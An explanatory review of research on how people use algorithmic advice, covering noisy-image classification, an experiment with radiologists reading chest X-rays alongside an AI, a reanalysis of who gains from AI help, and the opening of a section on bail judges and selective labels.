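People assisted by classifiers B and C did about as well as those classifiers alone, which they could have achieved by copying the classifiers' answers. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many reported gains from AI advice could likewise have been achieved by copying. Classifier A, however, helped people even though it was less accurate than they were on average. Copying it throughout would have made them worse, so they must have used it selectively. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, also found no sign of automation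 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily.

These participants seem to have used advice better than those who sorted coloured squares. In Tejeda and colleagues' study, the average participant's strategy for using each of the three classifiers beat 97%, 87% and 92% of randomly generated strategies. But many random strategies are absurd, such as following the classifier mainly when its confidence is low, so beating most of them is easier than coming close to the ideal. The researchers credit the feedback and the familiar objects, which they say let people judge their own certainty well. Bartlett and McCarley also gave feedback after every answer, so feedback alone cannot explain the difference.

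### When a pair can beat both of its members

A person and an algorithm can correct each other only on questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. The table shows three invented pairs, each answering 100 questions with two possible answers. The last column assumes each pair settles two out of three disagreements correctly.

| | Both right | Only person right | Only algorithm right | Both wrong | Pair right |
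|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 70% accurate, unrelated errors | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 77 |
| Both 70% accurate, similar errors | 65 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 72 |
| Person 70%, algorithm 90%, unrelated errors | 63 | 7 | 27 | 3 | 86 |

The first pair is clearly more accurate than either member alone. The second is only slightly more accurate, because it has only ten disagreements to settle. If its members made identical errors, they would never disagree and the pair could not improve on them. The third pair is less accurate than the algorithm alone. The algorithm is right in 27 of their 34 disagreements, so the pair would have to settle more than 79% of them correctly to beat it. When both members are equally accurate, the pair only has to settle more than half correctly.

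Confidence can help a pair settle disagreements because it gives some sign of who is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how much it helps in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They collected about 29,000 judgments from 145 people on 1,200 photographs, each shown at four levels of noise, and trained five image classifiers to four levels each. A statistical model combined the answers of a person and a classifier afterwards, so nobody saw an algorithm's answer while judging the photographs. At the highest noise level, the combination was right 64% of the time when the model used only their answers and 72% when it also used both sides' confidence.

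Steyvers and colleagues required a pair made up of a person and a classifier to outperform both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. This is a stricter test than outperforming each member of the pair alone, since a second opinion of any kind can help. The correlation was about 0.7 between different people's judgments, about the same between different classifiers' judgments, and only about 0.4 between people's and classifiers' judgments. A person could therefore gain more from a somewhat weaker classifier than from a second person.

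Their formula for a mixed pair has the same form as the one for the ideal combined d′ of a person and an aid with correlated errors. It turns the two requirements, different errors and similar accuracy, into a single condition. The weaker member can add to the stronger one's judgment in the ordinary way only if

correlation < weaker member's sensitivity ÷ stronger member's sensitivity

If the two members have sensitivities of 2 and 3, the limit is a correlation of 2/3. At that correlation, the best combination has a sensitivity of 3, the same as the stronger member alone. At higher correlations, the pair could gain only by giving the weaker member's evidence negative weight, which people are unlikely to do.

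It is harder for a mixed pair to outperform both two people and two classifiers. With the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues used for their prediction, the formula implies that a mixed pair beats both only if the classifier's sensitivity is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. If people's errors were unrelated to classifiers' errors, the range would be about 0.5 to 2.4. In 320 comparisons across noise levels, classifiers and amounts of training, mixed pairs likewise won only within a fairly narrow band of accuracy differences. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same model to combine people's judgments with those of language models.

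These are limits on what a good statistical rule could achieve with the two sets of answers. People who see an algorithm's advice and decide for themselves may do much worse, as they did in most of the experiments with simulated aids.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it keeps equal | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Same items for everyone | The cases | Who gains most from the algorithm |
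| Staircase or fitted curve | Each person's accuracy | How confidence and trust affect reliance |
| Classifiers trained to several levels | The cases, while the algorithm varies | How results depend on the algorithm's relative skill |

A staircase cannot show whether less able people gain more from an algorithm. Suppose two people working alone would be right 60% and 75% of the time on the same items, and both take an 80% accurate adviser's answer on a random half of them. The first gains 10 percentage points and the second gains 2.5. With a staircase, both are right 71% of the time alone and gain 4.5 points. Their difference in ability then appears in d instead of in their accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants ended up with an average d of just under 10, give or take about 3.

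A researcher could still ask whether people with a smaller d use advice differently. Rouder and Mehrvarz (2026) warn in *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* that such measures are noisy when each person does few trials, which makes links with other traits look weaker than they are. They propose statistical models that estimate everyone's level together and correct for this noise. Even a perfect measure of d would not answer the question about gains, because a staircase experiment gives the adviser the same lead over everyone.

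For the same reason, a staircase rules out the ordering that Caplin and colleagues wanted, in which the algorithm beats the average participant but not the best. If everyone is right 71% of the time, an algorithm that is right 80% of the time beats the best participant as well as the average one. But equal accuracy makes differences in confidence much easier to interpret than in the age task, where they were mixed up with differences in ability.

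Giving everyone the same items preserves differences in ability, but some items will be too easy or too hard to be informative. Tejeda and colleagues' participants were nearly always right on photographs without noise, and close to the one-in-16 chance level at the highest noise. The classifiers improved participants' accuracy mostly at the noise levels in between. Choosing photographs with a pilot study, as in the age task, removes items that are too easy or too hard for the group as a whole, but an item of medium difficulty for the group can still be trivial for its best member.

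Researchers can train a classifier to several levels of accuracy to check whether a finding depends on how good the algorithm is. The classifier's errors also depend on the pictures, unlike those of an aid that is right on a random 70% of items. However, more training may also change which pictures the classifier gets wrong and how confident it is, so a difference between classifiers A and C may not be due to accuracy alone.

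The same approach would suit the age task. By adding weaker age models, researchers could test whether well-calibrated people still gain more when the advice is often worse than their own judgment. They would need far more than 20 people per model, since the calibration effect was hard to measure precisely even with 493 people using one model.

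## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with an algorithm

Experimenters can blur a photograph or train a weaker classifier until people and the algorithm are as accurate as they want. With real X-rays, they can't adjust the difficulty of the cases or the skill of the experts. Agarwal and colleagues used real X-rays in a study first issued in July 2023 and last revised in August 2026. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read the chest X-rays of past patients, drawn from a set of 324. Some readings came with an AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither.

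The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, none of which were used in the experiment. It estimates the probability of each finding from the image alone. The clinical history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Some notes described symptoms and suspected conditions, while others contained only the word "Trauma". For each finding, radiologists used a slider to give a probability. Unless they had ruled the finding out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

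CheXpert dates from 2019, and the first experiment ran from January to May 2022, according to its registration, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023). Radiologists might respond differently to newer software.

### Three designs for expensive participants

Most of the radiologists worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals. Agarwal and colleagues paid these companies $7.50 to $13 per case, and the companies paid the radiologists by the case. At about $10 each, the 13,040 readings from these companies would have cost around $130,000. Caplin and colleagues paid at most about $7,300 for nine times as many judgments of faces.

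At these prices, giving the AI to one group of radiologists and withholding it from another would have been a poor use of money. Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so a small effect of the AI could easily disappear among the differences between the groups. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had every radiologist work under all four conditions and compared each person's readings with their own. They did this in three ways:

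| | Each patient once | Four sessions | Without the AI, then with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 159 | 33 | 35 |
| Patients per radiologist | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Readings per radiologist | 60 | 240 | 100 |
| Same patient with and without the AI | No | Yes, at least two weeks apart | Yes, always without it first |

Showing each patient to a radiologist only once rules out any memory of an earlier reading, but it cannot show how the AI's estimate changes her opinion of a particular X-ray. The four-session design can show this, because each radiologist read every patient's X-ray under every condition. She might remember the AI's estimate from an earlier session, but this does not seem to have happened, since radiologists' answers moved towards the estimate when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in a previous session. In the last design, memory of the AI's estimate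 cannot affect the reading without the AI, because that reading always comes first, but any improvement could come from looking at the X-ray a second time.

The 33 radiologists in the four-session design worked for a hospital group in Vietnam and were not paid for taking part. In the other two designs, Agarwal and colleagues randomly chose who could win the $120 bonus, and being eligible for it made no significant difference to the results.

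Comparing each radiologist's own readings across conditions made the estimate of the AI's effect more precise. The standard error is 0.4 percentage points using all the readings, but 1.8 points using only the first condition each radiologist encountered, which compares different people. Part of the increase comes from having only about an eighth as many readings.

### Agreement with five specialists

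Five chest specialists from Mount Sinai in New York, each with at least ten years' experience, read all 324 cases with the clinical history and without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues count a finding as present if the average probability the specialists assigned to it is above 50%. They call this the diagnostic standard and define accuracy as agreement with it.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid calling the consensus of several experienced specialists the truth because most chest findings have no definitive test. Confirming an enlarged heart, for example, takes further imaging, surgery or an autopsy. Where a test does exist, doctors order it mainly for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious, so patients with a confirmed answer are not typical. Agarwal and colleagues argue that patients would still benefit if diagnoses came closer to the specialists' consensus, and note that the US regulator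 often accepts similar standards when it evaluates medical AI. But the specialists were often unsure. For about three in ten combinations of patient and finding, their average estimate is not statistically distinguishable from 50%.

Radiologists' recommendations matched the standard 73% of the time. Only about 15% of cases needed follow-up, so a radiologist who never recommended it would have matched the standard about 85% of the time but missed every patient who needed it. The radiologists recommended follow-up in 31% of cases, and their choices imply that they typically considered a false alarm half as bad as a miss.

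Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with the AI using the area under the curve, or AUC, which does not depend on where each person draws this line. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the AI's estimate with a radiologist's gave an AUC of 0.88.

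Unlike in the age task, whether the AI beats the average participant can depend on whose readings set the correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues also built a standard from the participants' own readings, leaving out the radiologist being scored. On that standard, the AI beat only 43% of them. A consensus of participants probably favours participants, because they may share habits that the specialists do not. On the other hand, this standard averages about 16 readings per case instead of five. When Agarwal and colleagues kept the specialists' standard but dropped the cases the specialists were unsure about, the AI beat 61%.

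### What the AI and the clinical history changed

With only the X-ray, radiologists gave probabilities that were on average 22.6 percentage points from the standard, which is 0 or 100 for each finding. The table shows how the AI and the patient's history changed the distance of the radiologists' probabilities from the standard and from the AI's estimate.

| | Distance from the AI's estimate | Distance from the standard |
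|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 21.2 points | 22.6 points |
| Effect of adding the AI | −4.0 (standard error 0.3) | +0.3 (0.4) |
| Effect of adding the clinical history | −0.1 (0.2) | −0.9 (0.4) |

Radiologists used the AI, because their answers moved towards its estimates, but on average they came no closer to the standard. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from an improvement of about half a point to a worsening of about one point. The AI also added about six seconds to a reading that otherwise took around two and a half minutes.

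The average combines gains and losses in accuracy. Seeing the AI's estimate brought radiologists closer to the standard when the estimate was below 20%, but made them worse when it was in the middle of the range. The AI also improved the assessments of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were already confident that a finding was absent. Estimates above 80% were too rare to show a clear effect.

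Of the radiologists, 48% did better with the AI, and it is hard to predict which ones would. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 of the same radiologists on 15 findings. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology, familiarity with AI tools and accuracy without the AI all failed to predict who gained, although Martin later found larger gains among better-calibrated radiologists. The AI's errors mattered more. The further its estimate was from the specialists' answer, the less it helped and the more likely it was to do harm.

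Clinical history improved accuracy by about 4%. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, it is probably pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. The AI cannot make this distinction because its only input is the image. A judge may likewise have information about a defendant that an algorithm lacks.

The benefit was small, though, and less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. In cases where the specialists were sure, the history reduced the distance from the standard by 0.4 points (standard error 0.4). Correcting for radiologists whose stated probabilities were generally too high or too low lowered the reduction to 0.2 points (standard error 0.3). The specialists had also read the history, so part of the improvement may come from both groups seeing the same notes.

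### Too little weight on the AI

The radiologists moved towards the estimates of an AI that was better than most of them, but did not improve. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors, which they infer by comparing what each radiologist reported with what she should have concluded by combining her own reading with the AI's estimate.

The comparison uses odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the AI gives a certain estimate to patients with the finding than to patients without it. A rational radiologist multiplies her own odds by this ratio. Agarwal and colleagues allow for mistakes by adding two weights:

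log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate) + d × log(own odds)

If a radiologist uses the evidence correctly, b and d are both 1. In the model that best fits the radiologists, b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight and their own evidence nearly full weight.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is as likely as not, and the AI produces an estimate that it gives nine times as often to patients with the finding as to patients without it. Her odds should rise from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. If she gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.26, her odds rise to only 9^0.26 ≈ 1.8, a probability of 64%.

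Giving the AI too little weight wastes information but does not by itself make the AI harmful. The radiologist adjusts her judgment in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the AI changes her decision, the new decision is the right one given the evidence. This is strictly true only when d is exactly 1. People judging coloured squares also gave their simulated aid too little influence, but were still more accurate with it than without it.

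The estimate of 0.26 uses the probabilities exactly as radiologists entered them on the sliders. In another version of the analysis, Agarwal and colleagues first replaced each unaided probability with how often the standard was positive when that radiologist gave that probability. The weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own evidence. On those figures, radiologists underreacted to both and hardly favoured their own.

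### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues call the other error signal dependence neglect. They find that radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they were looking at. If a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspicious, it probably raised the AI's estimate too, so the estimate partly repeats what she already knows.

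Here is an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a lung opacity:

| | Have the opacity | Do not have it | Share who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint shadow, AI's estimate 20% | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| Faint shadow, AI's estimate higher | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| No shadow, AI's estimate 20% | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 55 | 795 | 6% |

A radiologist who sees a faint shadow and nothing else should put the chance of an opacity at 40%, because 40 of the 100 patients with a shadow have one. If she recommends follow-up only when the chance is above 50%, she does not recommend it for this patient.

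She then learns that the AI's estimate is 20%. This estimate is correct on average, since 20 of the 100 patients who receive it have an opacity. It is twice the 10% rate among all patients, so on its own it is evidence for an opacity, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If she treats it as independent, she multiplies her odds of 2 to 3 by 2.25, which gives 3 to 2, and raises her probability to 60%.

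But an estimate of 20% is low for patients with a shadow, half of whom got a higher one. She should have lowered her probability to 30%, the figure in the first row. Instead she now recommends follow-up for all 50 patients like this and is wrong about 35 of them, compared with 15 before she saw the AI's estimate, even though the estimate was accurate.

Underweighting the AI limits the damage. If she gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, she would move from 40% to about 45%, which is still the wrong direction but does not change her decision.

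The radiologists' reports show the same pattern. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it, whereas a rational reader would have given lower ones. Agarwal and colleagues also used their model to sort the readings by whether this error should make the AI helpful or harmful:

| Prediction if radiologists treat the AI as independent | Share of readings | Observed change in distance from the standard |
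|---|---|---|
| The AI helps | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Could go either way | 52% | +3.2 points |
| The AI harms | 23% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to +0.2 points. There is therefore no average effect because smaller losses on three quarters of the readings cancel a large benefit on the other quarter.

Most experiments with simulated aids could not have found this error, because treating the aid's random mistakes as independent of one's own is correct.

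The evidence that radiologists neglect the overlap is indirect, and Agarwal and colleagues had not planned this part of the analysis in advance. They tested one alternative explanation, that radiologists report the higher of their own probability and the AI's for fear of missing something. This cannot fully explain the results, because radiologists lowered their answers when the AI's estimate was very low.

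Another possibility is that radiologists took the AI's estimates at face value when they were too high. In the design that showed each patient once, the AI's average estimate was about 31%, while the specialists' standard was positive for only about 15% of the same patients, apparently on the same findings. The training material did not prepare radiologists for such a gap. Before starting, they had to answer a question in which an estimate of 80% meant that 80 cases in 100 were predicted to have the finding. A radiologist who moved her answers partway towards the AI's estimates would raise them in the middle of the range and lower them at the bottom, much as these radiologists did. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the errors come from faulty reasoning or from a mistaken idea of what the AI's predictions mean, and they do not report a test of this simple averaging. The explanation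 matters in practice because an estimate that is consistently too high can be corrected before anyone sees it.

### Sending each case to the radiologist or to the AI

A rational radiologist could never expect to do worse by seeing the AI's estimate, so there would be no reason to hide it from her. Since real radiologists sometimes do worse, Agarwal and colleagues consider a system that looks at the AI's estimate first and then chooses who decides: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the estimate. For each estimate, the system picks the option with the lowest total of

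m × (expected loss from errors) + cost of the radiologist's time

Missing a finding costs m dollars, and a false alarm costs about half that. A radiologist costs $10 per case, and the AI costs nothing.

For lung opacities, the best policy gives nearly all cases to the AI if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists get more of the cases, up to 51%, and they decide most of these without the AI. The AI alone does better than a radiologist who can see its estimate when that estimate is close to zero, but the radiologist does better alone when the estimate is uncertain. The policy with the fewest costly errors also saves about $4.90 per case in radiologists' time compared with having radiologists read everything unaided.

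These savings assume that each case involves a single finding. In practice, a radiologist who has to check the same X-ray for a broken rib still has to open it, even if the AI has already assessed it for opacity. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read as they did in the experiment. If they knew they were getting only cases where the AI's prediction was uncertain, they might expect more disease and change their answers. Finally, the calculation uses the specialists' standard. The AI would probably decide fewer cases under the standard built from participants' own readings, by which it beat fewer than half of the radiologists.

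Letting the AI decide alone also needs legal permission. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* counts more than 700 radiology models cleared by the US regulator, but only a few may operate without a physician reading the image. Keeping the AI's estimate from a radiologist needs no such permission, though a hospital might find it hard to explain after a missed diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues recommend this division of work only if the errors cannot be corrected, and their experiment did not try to correct them through training or feedback.

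### Between the laboratory and the clinic

In this experiment, the radiologists read real X-rays with a real algorithm, which is much closer to practice than judging faces or dots. But the X-rays came from past cases, so a missed finding could not affect a patient's care or lead to a lawsuit.

There is some evidence that the participating radiologists took the task seriously. Agarwal and colleagues compared them with the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays at Stanford, when patients' care did depend on the readings. Each group disagreed with the specialists' standard on 19.4% of answers. The comparison relied on software to turn the original written reports into yes-or-no answers, and it covers only readings without the AI. Radiologists might read X-rays equally well in both settings but be less willing to overrule an algorithm when they could be blamed for the result.

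Studies of live care include these pressures but have trouble establishing who was right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at patients in the hospital system that introduced an AI for blood clots in the lungs, focusing on those whom radiologists had diagnosed with a clot when the AI predicted none. In 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have cleared by then.

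## Does the age-guessing result hold for radiologists?

The AI did not help radiologists on average, but Caplin and colleagues had mainly asked who gains from an AI. In their age-guessing task, less able people gained more, and among equally able people, the better calibrated gained more. Martin, who co-wrote that study, looked for the same two associations in the public records of the 227 radiologists. The current version of this analysis is dated 15 November 2026.

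### Scoring radiologists like age-guessers

The radiologists gave probabilities for 15 findings that the AI also predicted, such as fluid around the lungs or a broken rib. Martin treated any probability above 50% as "present" and the rest as "absent", and did the same with the five specialists' average. A radiologist's accuracy on a patient is the share of findings where their answer matches the specialists' answer. This turned 314,400 probabilities into 8,500 radiologist-patient pairs, each with a figure for how much the AI improved accuracy.

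For 68 of the radiologists, that figure compares the same patient with and without the AI. The other 159 saw each patient only once, so Martin took their average accuracy on the 30 patients they read with the AI and subtracted their accuracy on one patient they read without it.

He measured each radiologist's ability and calibration as in the age task, but left out the patient he was scoring. If he had included that patient, a single mistake without the AI would have made the radiologist seem both less able and more helped by the AI.

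Yu and colleagues showed how large this error can be, using 140 of the same radiologists. When they measured skill and improvement on the same patients, each extra point of unaided error seemed to add 0.36 points of improvement with the AI. But when they used separate patients, they could not distinguish the association from zero.

### Who gained

Radiologists were right on 90.09% of findings without the AI and 90.61% with it. That gain of 0.52 percentage points amounts to about one more correct answer for every 13 patients. Accuracy was high partly because several of the findings are rare, so "absent" is nearly always the right answer for those.

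Martin then related each radiologist's improvement to ability and calibration, first separately and then together. The table shows the change in improvement, in percentage points, for each additional standard deviation of ability or calibration.

| Traits in the regression | Ability | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ability only | −0.339 (p = 0.052) | |
| Calibration only | | −0.009 (p = 0.96) |
| Both | −0.685 (p = 0.005) | +0.493 (p = 0.026) |

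With both traits in the regression, the associations have the same direction as in the age task. They are much weaker separately because the more able radiologists also tended to be better calibrated. Ability goes with a smaller gain and calibration with a larger one, so each hides the other. The coefficients imply a correlation r between the two traits of roughly 0.7:

−0.685 + 0.493 × r ≈ −0.339

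A hospital that gave the AI only to its best-calibrated radiologists would therefore gain nothing extra, because they would also tend to be its most able. In the age task, the same calculation with Caplin and colleagues' published coefficients gives a correlation of about 0.44. Calibration alone would have predicted only about 0.4 points of extra gain there, instead of 1.35. In both studies, calibration helps predict the gain from AI mainly among people of similar ability.

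The model predicts that a radiologist one standard deviation below average in ability and one above in calibration would gain about 1.7 points, while one with the opposite traits would lose about 0.7. In the age task, even the group that gained least gained 2.7 points. Few radiologists fit either description, because those with higher ability are usually better calibrated.

### How firm the association is

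Martin repeated the analysis in 15 other ways. Better calibration was associated with a larger gain in all 15, but the association was no longer significant at the 5% level in nine. The association with ability lost significance in three. Some of the checks are below, with standard errors in brackets.

| Radiologists included | Ability | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| All 227 | −0.69 (0.25) | +0.49 (0.22) |
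| Each patient once (159) | −0.75 (0.40) | +0.48 (0.35) |
| Four sessions (33) | −0.41 (0.14) | +0.15 (0.15) |
| Without the AI, then with it (35) | −0.70 (0.36) | +0.81 (0.31) |
| First two designs together (192) | −0.65 (0.29) | +0.39 (0.26) |
| List of 140 supplied with Yu and colleagues' code | −0.43 (0.33) | +0.34 (0.29) |

Some loss of significance is expected in smaller groups because their estimates are less precise, but the differences between designs are more worrying. Only one design clearly shows the calibration association on its own, and in that design radiologists always got a second look at the X-ray along with the AI. Well-calibrated radiologists may simply make better use of a second look, because they know which of their first answers were doubtful. Without the 35 radiologists in that design, the association could be chance (p = 0.13). It is weakest in the four-session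 design, which avoids this problem but had only 33 radiologists.

The result also depends on how one measures calibration. The main measure compares average confidence with average accuracy. Martin also sorted the stated probabilities into ten bands and compared each band with how often the finding was present. With this measure, the association fell to 0.36 (p = 0.24). The age-guessing result was more robust to a similar change. When Caplin and colleagues used different measures of both accuracy and calibration in their online appendix, the calibration effect was still 3.5 times its standard error.

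When Martin replaced the specialists' answers with the average of other participants' readings, the calibration association rose to 0.67 (p = 0.001). The result therefore doesn't depend on the opinions of five specialists at one hospital.

Noise in the ability scores could also create a false link between ability and calibration, as it could in the age task. Caplin and colleagues checked for this using people who never saw the AI, and corrected their estimates for noise. All the radiologists used the AI, so there was no comparison group, and Martin's checks don't correct for noise. Leaving one patient out of the ability score stops a single lapse from counting twice, but the score still includes luck from the other patients.

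Martin did not register the analysis in advance, and he was testing a result he had helped to produce. He has released the data and code, so others can try analyzing the data differently. An independent test would still be more convincing, ideally with new radiologists.

Neither study randomized calibration, so other differences between people could explain why better-calibrated people gained more. In the income-prediction experiment by Ma and colleagues, feedback did change people's calibration. When participants disagreed with the AI, those who had received feedback were more likely than those who hadn't to side with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. Calibration should help in this way, but a similar experiment with radiologists is needed to test whether it does.

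### Why an earlier analysis found no clear pattern

Yu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that weaker radiologists do not consistently gain more from AI help. They found that the AI's effect did vary between radiologists. Average error fell by 0.47 points in the half who gained most and rose by 0.36 in the other half, but unaided skill did not reliably predict which half a radiologist would be in. Less skilled radiologists seemed to gain more on three of the 15 findings, but none of these associations remained significant after correcting for testing 15 findings at once. On 12 of the 15, radiologists who were better without the AI were still better with it.

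Yu and colleagues measured skill by absolute error, the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' average. Suppose the specialists put a finding at 0%, one radiologist says 10% and another says 40%. Their errors are 10 and 40 points, but Martin counts both as right because both are below 50%. If the AI then moves the second radiologist to 20%, her error falls by 20 points, while her accuracy in Martin's analysis stays the same.

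Absolute error mixes ability with confidence, because a radiologist who is usually right can lower her error by giving more extreme probabilities without changing any yes-or-no answer. If ability and calibration have opposite associations with the gain, absolute error may be only weakly associated with it. But Yu and colleagues also used a measure based only on how well radiologists ranked patients, and it did not predict the gain either.

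The two analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that less skilled radiologists tended to gain more, but this was not significant in either analysis when skill was the only trait considered. The number of radiologists also affects the results. Among the 140 on the supplied list, neither association is clear, even with Martin's measures and both traits in the regression. Martin could not confirm that this list exactly matches Yu and colleagues' sample.

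The experiment was not planned to answer this question. Rajpurkar (2024) reports in *Reporting Summary* that the planned number of readings came from a pilot with five radiologists, in which the AI had improved accuracy on one finding by 1.5 points. The number was chosen to detect an average effect of that size, and finding out which radiologists gain more than others usually takes a larger sample.

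### Faces and X-rays side by side

As intended, the algorithm did better than the average participant and worse than the best in both experiments. The last two rows show how much the gain changes with each additional standard deviation of one trait when the other is held fixed.

| | Faces | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 732 members of the public | 227 radiologists |
| Accuracy without the AI | 65.5% | 90.1% |
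| The AI's rank among people | Top 6% | Better than 78% |
| Average gain in accuracy | 6.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Higher ability | Smaller gain (−2.16) | Smaller gain (−0.69) |
| Better calibration | Larger gain (+1.35) | Larger gain (+0.49) |

The radiology column combines two analyses. Agarwal and colleagues ranked the AI by its area under the curve on two broad findings, while the accuracy and gains come from Martin's yes-or-no answers on all 15 findings.

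The pattern of who gains carried over to radiologists better than the size of the gain. A forecast based on the age task would have been right about both directions but badly wrong about the average benefit.

The direction of the effect of ability was easier to predict, because it follows almost arithmetically from the algorithm outperforming people. Calibration is a harder test of whether the age task can stand in for radiology, and the evidence for it is weaker.

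### Why the average gain was so much smaller

Radiologists had less room to improve because they were already right on nine findings in ten, but this explains only part of the difference. The AI removed about a fifth of the errors people made when guessing ages from faces (6.9 of 34.5 points), but only about a twentieth of the radiologists' errors (0.52 of 9.91).

The AI's lead was also smaller. If ability follows a normal distribution, an algorithm that beats 94% of people is about 1.6 standard deviations above average, and one that beats 78% is about 0.8 above. With half the lead and the same reliance, one might expect the AI to remove about a tenth of the errors. That is closer to the twentieth it actually removed, but the comparison is rough because the two ranks come from different measures.

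The AI's rank among radiologists may also overstate how useful its probabilities were. The area under the curve depends only on how well the AI orders patients. An AI that gave 45% to every patient with a finding and 30% to everyone else would get a perfect score, but it would never put a finding above 50%. A radiologist who moved towards its numbers would often become less sure of correct answers. The X-ray AI's probabilities were on average about twice as high as they should have been, whereas the AI's probabilities in the age task matched the outcomes.

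The radiologists' errors fit this explanation. Yu and colleagues found that the AI increased radiologists' error by about 2.9 points when its probability was 20 to 40 points too high, and reduced their error by about 2.7 points when its probability was too low by the same amount. But they warn against treating such patterns as causal, because both the AI's errors and the radiologists' depend on the patient. Testing the explanation would require showing some radiologists the original probabilities and others a corrected version.

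Patient histories are unlikely to be the main reason radiologists gained less than age-guessers, even though age-guessers had no comparable information to give them grounds to overrule the AI. Half of the readings came with a history, and Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference in the AI's average effect between readings with and without one. Payment is also an unlikely reason, since the chance of a bonus made no significant difference.

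Radiologists also seem to have relied on the AI less. The AI moved their probabilities only about a fifth closer to its own, whereas people judging faces achieved roughly 60% of the improvement they would have gained by always copying it. Radiologists may trust their own reading because they have trained for years. They may also have found this AI less convincing, or X-rays may prompt more second-guessing than faces do. The two experiments cannot distinguish these explanations because they differed in participants, task and algorithm.

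## Judges who overrule an algorithm in bail decisions

A bail judge decides whether someone who has just been arrested waits for trial at home or in jail. This decision takes effect, unlike those of the radiologists reading old X-rays. Many judges now see an algorithm's recommendation before they decide. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who were free to overrule such a recommendation. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in 2025.

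The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The outcome is pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 16% of those released committed misconduct.

The algorithm adds up points for things like age, past convictions and pending charges. It recommends jail for defendants with the highest score for risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. Judges jailed 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of the people it recommended jailing. These figures partly reflect who could pay bail, because Angelova and colleagues count a defendant who could not pay as jailed and one who paid as released. Of the defendants released against the algorithm's advice, 82% had been given cash bail.

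By law, judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct. This makes them easier to evaluate than sentencing judges, who may ignore a risk score because they also care about punishment or deterrence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, call the difficulty created by these other goals the omitted payoff problem.

### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. The algorithm would also release 80, but only 70 of them are people the judge released. Eight of those 70 commit misconduct. The judge jailed the other ten, so nobody knows whether they would have committed misconduct if released. If none of them would have, the algorithm's rate is 8 in 80, or 10%, and the judge did worse. If all ten would have, its rate is 18 in 80, or 22.5%, and the judge did better.

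This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision being evaluated also determines which outcomes anyone can see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its example but notes that the problem arises wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. A bank, for instance, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In the bail data, the two extreme assumptions give a range of 0% to 98% for the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm.

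If the judge jailed the ten defendants because of something missing from the algorithm's data, such as a threat to a witness, they were probably more dangerous than released defendants with the same score. Assuming that both groups would have behaved alike would then probably understate the risk of releasing the ten.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues avoid the problem by using the way cases reach judges. The court never closes and judges work rotating shifts, so which judge a person gets is nearly random among people arrested at similar times. The judges therefore see similar defendants, but some release just over 70% of them and others more than 95%.

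If a judge releases every defendant with a score below some cut-off, the algorithm would release the same people using that cut-off, with the same misconduct rate. Because defendants were assigned to judges at random, that rate should also hold for other judges' defendants below the cut-off, including those whom stricter judges jailed.

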